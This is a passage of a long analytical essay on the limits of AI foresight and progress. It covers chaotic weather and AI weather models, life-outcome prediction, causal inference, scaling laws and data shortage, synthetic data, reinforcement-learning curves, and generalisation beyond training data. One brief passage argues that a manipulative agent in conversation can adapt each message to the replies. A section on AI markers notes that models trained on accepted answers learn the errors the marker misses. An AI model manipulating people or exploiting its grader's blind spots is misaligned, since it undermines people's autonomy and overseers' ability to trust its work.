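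Today's weather forecasts have not reached the fixed limit that Lorenz described. Errors in measuring large weather systems usually ruin a forecast before the butterfly effect does, and the butterfly effect would dominate only if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Better measurements should still help, and one study found that a tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

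How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on what it predicts. *Living with the butterfly effect* reports that sets of forecasts, run from slightly different starting states, can stay more accurate than historical averages for more than two weeks. They work best for conditions averaged over large areas and long periods.

AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Two of the best known, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather. Vonich and Hakim kept GraphCast's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the starting weather, bringing its forecasts closer to what had happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average.

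In 61 cases, researchers fitted a forecast's starting state to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days, meaning that the predicted departures from normal had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

Nobody can forecast next month's weather this way, because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance. But in every case they tested, Vonich and Hakim found a starting state that produced an accurate forecast for the fourth week. They argue that no such state should exist if small-scale chaos really erased all information about the large patterns within two weeks.

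One objection is that AI models understate how fast errors grow. Selz and Craig (2023) gave Pangu-Weather and a conventional physics-based model several starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement error. The physics-based forecasts diverged extremely fast in the first few hours, but Pangu-Weather's diverged so slowly that after three days the energy of the differences was about 100,000 times too small. Taken at face value, this slow divergence would imply there is no limit to how far ahead one can forecast the weather.

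Newer models have the same problem. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, concluded that four models that produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduce the early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence is thinner here because it comes from a single starting date. Three of the models also began with small-scale errors so large that no further growth was expected.

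*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing butterfly effect in AI models to training data that leave out small and fast processes. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Leaving out the details apparently helps AI models forecast the large patterns, because they learn the average effect of small processes without reproducing their rapid error growth.

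In the same study, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves ahead one hour at a time behaved more like a physics-based model than the version that moves ahead a day at a time. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the daily version. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the hourly version needs 24 steps to cover each day and can make new errors at every step.

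Vonich and Hakim compared GraphCast with the real atmosphere, not with another run of the same model. They suggest that GraphCast's missing butterfly effect may be realistic, if small errors barely affect the large patterns. But adjusting the starting state can also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error on the fourth day fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

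A later paper by Vonich and Hakim, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), further weakens the case for a longer limit. They kept the recorded starting weather and made small changes to GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This cut the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from changing the starting weather. Good hindsight forecasts therefore don't show that the adjusted starting weather was closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim now say it is uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because the method may just have fitted each particular sequence of weather.

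Two weeks is therefore still a reasonable estimate of the limit for detailed forecasts, but it hasn't been proven. An older estimate of a different limit was badly wrong. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, forecasting from past weather alone was once thought to require about 10^30 years of records. That figure assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and about 40 years of records have been enough for them to rival physics-based models.

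### Predicting people's lives

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but nobody has equations for people's lives, so predicting them depends on finding patterns in data. The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran in 2017, tested how well this works.

The Fragile Families Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also provided outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Researchers had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

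Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods. The organisers scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with no information about the family. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

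The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Different methods made similar mistakes about the same families, which suggests that the main problem was the data. If 100 families have identical records and 20 of them are evicted, no method can tell from those records which 20 will be. The best possible forecast is a 20% chance of eviction for each family. A later section covers the equivalent limit for language models, called the irreducible loss.

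Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed, and published the results in 2024 in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Some important events happened after the child turned nine, when the contestants' data ended. The surveys also omitted some things that mattered and measured others too crudely. Lundberg and colleagues distinguish these gaps from a second source of error, having too few examples to learn the patterns that the data do contain.

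The second source could be substantial, because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and far more variables than families. The best scores are not an upper limit, even for these records. More families or newer methods might raise them somewhat, and better records might raise them further. But some later events, such as an accident, may depend on chance in ways no survey of nine-year-olds could capture.

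### Why some questions need experiments

Even unlimited data can leave a question open if they only record what people happened to do. Suppose half the children in a town have a private tutor. Of those with a tutor, 80% pass an exam, compared with 40% of the others. Tutoring might be the cause. It might also have no effect at all, if the families who hire tutors have children who would do well anyway. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if the town gave every child a tutor:

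| | Tutoring causes the difference | Tutoring has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with a tutor, in the records | 80% | 80% |
| Pass rate without a tutor, in the records | 40% | 40% |
| Pass rate if every child gets a tutor | 80% | 60% |

Recording a million more children would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same records. An experiment in which the town assigned tutors by lottery would, because the children with tutors would then have, on average, the same backgrounds as the others. Under the first explanation, the pass rates would still be 80% and 40%, but under the second they would both be 60%.

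This problem has misled doctors. For years, women who took hormones after the menopause seemed to have much less heart disease than women who did not. Then a US trial, the Women's Health Initiative, randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo. The results, published in 2002, showed slightly more heart disease in the hormone group. The earlier pattern probably arose partly because women who chose to take hormones were already healthier and wealthier.

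Researchers can sometimes identify causes without an experiment. If the town also had good records of the children's earlier grades and family backgrounds, researchers could compare similar children with and without tutors. Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning people to smoke. But such conclusions need assumptions from outside the data, such as that no unrecorded difference explains the result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have worked out which assumptions are enough to answer which causal questions. A more intelligent agent could think of better comparisons and cheaper experiments, but if two explanations predict the same records, it would still have to intervene or find another kind of evidence to decide between them.

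### Steering what cannot be predicted

An agent can sometimes get what it wants from a system without predicting it. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that score well and send it back. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes this the main objection to the essay, arguing that intelligence is mostly about making things happen and only partly about forecasting them.

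Feedback makes this possible. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and always knew its path to within 0.1 mm. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the player would measure and correct it. The ball could stay on course for thousands of bounces, although nobody could predict even 13 of them without corrections.

Chaos can reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle. In the 1980s, NASA used a similar sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it had not been built to visit, using small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon.

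Control also has limits. The agent must receive new measurements faster than the errors grow. Engineers have proved that, for simple systems in which errors grow fivefold per step, a controller needs at least log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits of information per step. The agent must also react in time and be able to push the system hard enough to correct the errors. Nobody has the equipment to steer the weather this way, but people can build flood defences, which work regardless of when a storm arrives.

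*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that chaos doesn't stop an agent from being powerful, since people can't predict chaotic systems either and have still built cities and aircraft. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from pinball that a superintelligence would be weak. It doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some forecasts can't be made very accurate. That limit matters most when an agent can't correct its course after acting.

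A manipulator in a conversation can usually hear each reply and adjust the next message, even if nobody could predict what the other person will say in an hour. Chaos in the brain would therefore protect people much less than Heninger and Johnson suggest, at least while the conversation continues.

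## Whether learning systems run out of data

Some of a language model's error in predicting text will remain however good the model is, as it would for a forecaster with 100 identical family records. This remaining error is called the irreducible loss. The rest of the loss falls as developers build larger models and train them on more text, so a shortage of text could stop the improvement before only the irreducible loss is left.

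### How loss falls with size and data

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about 0.8 English words on average. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(p), which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

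L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (roughly, the network's weights), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow, so the total loss approaches E.

Hoffmann's team used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the experiments badly. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. One cause was rounding, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other cause, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was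 that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

Here are the results for a model of Chinchilla's size, using the unrounded 2022 constants and the corrected ones:

| | 2022 constants | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| **Total loss** | **1.921** | **1.974** |
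| Data term, 14 trillion tokens | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| **Total loss with ten times the data** | **1.852** | **1.931** |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Ten times the data lowers the loss by 3.6% with the old constants and by only 2.2% with the corrected ones. Even with unlimited data, the model-size term would remain, so a 70-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of about 1.78 with the old constants. With the corrected constants, no model of any size could get below 1.82. The two fits come from the same set of experiments, so we don't know the irreducible loss very precisely.

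Chinchilla's practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up better. Besiroglu and colleagues' correction agrees with that ratio, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust.

### What the irreducible loss does and doesn't limit

Some of what comes next in a text depends on facts that the earlier text doesn't contain. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post on an AI forum, gives the example of someone who mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. Even a superintelligence couldn't work out from this whether the third is male or female. Much of the irreducible loss probably comes from missing facts like this, or from writers choosing freely between words like "big" and "large".

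The number also depends on the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the same formula to a different collection of web pages and got an irreducible loss, E, of about 1.87. A fitted E may also include loss from patterns in the text that this type of network can't learn, in which case a better design could achieve a lower loss.

Irreducible loss doesn't limit a model's ability to solve problems. A model that proves a theorem doesn't need to guess the words a particular mathematician would have used, since any valid proof will do. Text with only one correct continuation has no irreducible loss. If a sentence gives a 500-digit number and then lists its prime factors in order, the number determines every digit of the factors. A perfect predictor would have to factor the number, which may be far beyond any human or existing computer.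 A model that reached the irreducible loss on all text would therefore be superhuman at some tasks.

Average loss is also a poor measure of rare but important abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that token, and a model that assigns it 100% has a loss of zero. Their average losses differ by only 0.00046, about a hundredth of the reduction in loss Chinchilla would get from ten times the data.

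Real models show something similar. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much training compute as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and was trained on much less data. Under the corrected formula, their losses differ by only about 0.03. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

### How much text is there?

In *Will we run out of data?*, a study for Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that AI developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) later moved the date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032.

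Their estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on and that developers can usefully repeat it a few times, which gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

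The largest training datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, growing from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would take about four years.

The forecast date moved because of two discoveries. Carefully filtered web pages were better training material than books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock of training data about fivefold. Repeating data also worked better than expected, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five. Because the forecast changed this much in two years, its error bars should be wide.

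When the data runs out also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. Many train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the leading developers would run out of text in 2027 if they used five times that ratio, and in 2025 if they used 100 times.

Epoch doesn't seem to have revised the range since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites 2026 to 2032, and adds that some leading researchers think developers have already used up the good text. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their datasets.

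Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, about 85,000 times as many as Chinchilla's. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the model would have about 20 trillion parameters and be trained on about 400 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, its loss would be only 0.02 above the irreducible loss, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. If so, the text would run out when average prediction could improve only slightly, though eliminating the last 0.02 could still add valuable abilities.

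However, this is a very long extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to small training runs and using it to predict the results of larger ones, including some with 50 times the compute. The formula fitted the full set of results well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### Getting more from the same text

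The easiest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Muennighoff's team found that repetition could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. But each pass teaches the model less than the one before, so the benefit is limited. If each pass were worth 10% less than the previous one, for example, even endless repetition would only be worth ten times the original data. Muennighoff's team put the real maximum between 3 and 15 times. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for no more than five, because getting closer to 15 would waste enormous amounts of compute. Datasets are growing 2.4-fold a year, so a fivefold gain would cover less than two years of growth.

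Developers can also keep the data fixed and build a larger model, which reduces the model-size term in the formula but not the data term. In a simple calculation with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could provide the same gains as up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

There is more human data, but it is less useful or harder to get. Private messages and closed social media might raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Using them would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously violate people's privacy. All the images and video on the web amount to perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues don't consider enough to prevent a bottleneck. Paying people to write enough new text is also impractical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about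 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Better selection has probably helped more than any of these, though it is limited to text that already exists. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that most of the improvement in mathematics came from collecting high-quality datasets, including university exercises. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a fairly small study that reached a similar conclusion about progress in the text-prediction stage of training from 2019 to 2025. Stanford HAI says that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful pruning and curation.

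The last possibility is a method that learns more from each token. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that any learner starting from nothing will need a lot of data, because the inductive bias that would let it learn from less is knowledge that has to come from somewhere. This seems right, but it matters most for the first capable system, since its successors can start from a copy of what it learned.

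### Training models on their own output

AI systems can produce text far faster than people. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Such text, called synthetic data when used for training, would end the shortage if it worked as well as human writing.

The main danger is model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and loses some of the variety in the original text. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human writing, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of leaving it out of a 1,000-word sample. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Larger samples slow this loss, but rare words, facts and styles still disappear first.

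Keeping the human text in the training data prevents most of the damage. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two cases mathematically for a simple model that fits a line to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the last, the errors add up, and after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate instead, the i-th generation adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first. The total is then at most

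1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first generation's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Large language models are much more complicated, but experiments with them have also shown that accumulating data avoids collapse.

But avoiding collapse doesn't make a model better. Stanford HAI reports that mixing synthetic text with real text can speed up training by five to ten times, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace missing human text in the first stage of training.

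Synthetic data become much more useful when something other than the model checks them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation one time in ten. A developer can have it make 100 attempts, test each answer by putting it back into the equation, and keep the ten or so that are right. The model then trains on examples that nobody had to write and that are better than its average work.

Self-play is similar, with the rules of the game as the check. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games. It could generate as many games as its computers allowed, and its opponent always improved along with it. But self-play teaches a program only about the positions it reaches. KataGo also learned mainly from self-play, and it had apparently seen too few of the large rings of stones that amateurs later used to beat it. In a game like chess, a program also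 learns less from the results once almost every game is a draw.

### Reinforcement learning curves that level off

Language models now learn from mathematics and programming problems in much the same way, through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The next section covers the dispute over whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

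Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the gains grow with compute. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training models on mathematics problems, most of them with 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly tested each model on them, with 16 attempts per problem. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

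R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) At C = C_mid, the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

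Several changes to the training method shifted the asymptote. In an early version, calculating the network's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that generates answers and the one that updates the weights had been rounding slightly differently, which disrupted training. When Khatri and colleagues repeated their full method three times, the asymptote varied by only about 0.02, so an increase of 0.09 is unlikely to be chance.

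A different training objective, larger batches of problems and room for longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) also raised the asymptote. A larger model had a much higher asymptote and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Some of these improvements looked bad at first because small batches and shorter answers gave better scores early in training, though they levelled off sooner.

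Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, and then found that undoing any one of them barely changed the asymptote and mostly slowed training. They suggest that the parts overlap, so one can make up for another's absence. For example, the 32-bit fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model in the combined method, but it still helped the larger model.

The asymptote is therefore a ceiling for one model, one training method and one set of problems. It also depends partly on the choice of curve, because every S-curve of this kind levels off. The best evidence that the curves are realistic is that they predicted later results. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the scores up to 100,000. For the larger model, they extrapolated to nearly three times the GPU-hours used for the fit. These tests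 don't rule out slow gains much later, and a developer who sees a run level off can still change the method.

### When nobody can cheaply check the answer

Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly by letting AI systems learn from their own actions in simulations and the real world. AI systems already learn this way when a computer can check the result, as with mathematical proofs written in Lean.

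Most work has no check like this. In Khatri and colleagues' usual set-up, each training step used 768 attempts, so 1,000 steps would need 768,000 checks. A computer can compare that many numerical answers with the correct ones very quickly. A teacher marking the same number of essays, at ten minutes each, would need about 64 years of full-time work.

Developers can use another AI model as the marker, but its mistakes matter more as the task gets harder. Suppose a marker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones:

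| Attempts that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The same marker is excellent for easy problems but nearly useless for those at the edge of the model's ability, where new training data would help most. Training on the accepted answers then teaches the model to make the kinds of mistakes the marker misses. Human markers have the same weakness, since false claims in the persuasion experiments were about as persuasive as true ones. Villalobos and colleagues are likewise unsure whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics, programming and games will carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

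One way to get more data is to pay experts to write out their reasoning. A commenter on *we run out of data in 2028-2031* compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers turned specialists' knowledge into rules by hand. Paying experts produces good data, but it is slow and very expensive, and the experts can demonstrate only what they already know how to do.

Villalobos and colleagues expect that, to go beyond what people know, AI systems will probably have to learn from experiments and other contact with the real world. Feedback from the real world is reliable but often slow. A chemistry robot may get results within hours, but a business strategy that needs ten years to succeed or fail provides one result per decade, and that result depends on many things besides the strategy.

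## Whether learned abilities extend beyond the training data

If AI systems could only reproduce what is in their training data, they could not get far beyond what people already know, even with unlimited data. Learning theory, the mathematics of when patterns found in examples hold for new cases, guarantees success on some new cases, but only when they come from the same source as the examples. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most discoveries.

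### What learning theory guarantees

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of hypotheses, H, and picks one that is right about every training example. The examples are independent random draws from one source. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about more than a share ε of the cases from that source. A bad hypothesis gets m examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, the learner needs

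m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a million hypotheses, an error of 1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 1,700 examples. A trillion hypotheses would need only about 3,100.

The formula is much less useful for large neural networks. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that the formula requires about 78 trillion independent examples. Real networks generalise from far fewer, for reasons the next section covers.

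The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the training data. Suppose a learner uses data from weekday journeys to predict travel times. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions for weekdays but different ones for Sundays fit the data equally well, and no amount of weekday data can determine which is right.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the learner will be wrong about Sundays, although people sometimes treat it as proof of failure. The learner may have an inductive bias toward the correct rule, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs some such bias.

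*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) claims that formal bounds explain why language models fail to produce scientific data beyond their training distribution. It defines the reach of the training data as the set of input-output pairs that have a non-zero probability in the data. Taken literally, for a finite dataset this set contains only the examples themselves. But a system that has learned to carry digits can still add 20-digit numbers, even though there are about 10^40 possible pairs and almost none of their sums are in any dataset.

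The same paper defines a "Past Information Boundary" from the dates of the training data. This boundary is a real limit, since a model can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody had run when its data were collected. It can only infer the result from what it knows, as a scientist must do before running an experiment.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, which already divides the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be excellent at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, a single AI system might surpass people only in speed and memory.

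They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text includes only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

The thought experiment removes the evidence as well as the concepts. Texts from before Newton contain no measurements of the slow drift in Mercury's orbit or of the light that hot objects give off. No person could have discovered relativity from those texts either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein already had calculus, the equations of electromagnetism and the geometry of curved spaces.

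It's also hard to distinguish inventing new concepts from combining old ones. The derivative, the central concept of calculus, can be defined using subtraction, division and the idea of getting ever closer to a value. Greek mathematicians had all three. The difficult part was finding this combination among countless useless ones, which makes invention look like a search.

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposed the barrier and argues for it on philosophical grounds. He holds that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. But Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, mainly discusses consciousness, arguing that a computer can simulate it without having it. That distinction matters less for ability, because if a simulated physicist writes down the correct equations, we can use them as we would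 a real physicist's.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues more broadly that neural networks cannot become AGI at any scale because they are static function approximators that can't restructure themselves. The argument is conceptual and draws on older philosophical arguments. It overlooks that an AI system can write notes, run programs and be trained further, even if its weights stay fixed while it answers a question.

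Chess provides some evidence against the barrier. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that did not seem to be present in human games. They showed examples to four top grandmasters, who all then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. AlphaZero learned these concepts by playing itself, so neural networks can form useful concepts that they did not get from people. However, chess has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of games overnight, whereas physicists have to test new concepts with slow experiments.

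### Language models that stop in 1930

Researchers have begun to build models for a test like the one Hassabis suggested. They are building new ones because asking a modern model to forget what happened after 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), an overview of such models.

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that a model's knowledge of how scientific disputes ended can distort tests of its reasoning. A 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI had to pick, from pairs of rival explanations, the one that reinterpreted the evidence. Three of the five pairs came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the usual names. When the researchers renamed every variable, it was right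 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Only relativity stayed at 100%, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model had apparently remembered the other historical answers rather than worked them out.

Talkie seems to be the largest model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained this 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then tested whether it and smaller models of the same kind could write programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem.

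The models solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the example was a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which goes only a little beyond the training data.

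*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a more direct attempt at physics. The model was trained on text from before 1900 and then on observations that contradict the physics of that time, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on its developer's own physics test. This is weak evidence of discovery, because the developer knew which observations would turn out to matter, and much of the difficulty in 1900 was that nobody knew this.

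These models are also too weak for their failures to mean much. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several of them on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions:

| Model | Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues' own model) | 1700–1913 | 43.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 50.8% |
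| talkie | up to 1930 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 77.4% |

Guessing would score about 25%. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on modern text and still couldn't do physics research. A model about as capable would fail to discover relativity whether or not the abstraction barrier exists.

Better versions may be possible, since Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. They would also have to keep modern facts out of the training data. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and an earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed. If the data included a few pages of a later physics book, the model could appear to discover an idea it had learned from them.

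### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might take models beyond human text, since it rewards any method that gets the right answer, including one that nobody has written down. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

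They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original (base) model has a 5% chance of solving each per attempt. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

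Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but that the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

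The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model was also already fairly likely to produce the answers the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them fundamentally new ones.

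Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain part of the problem. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success, so the model learns least from the hardest problems, even though they could teach it the most.

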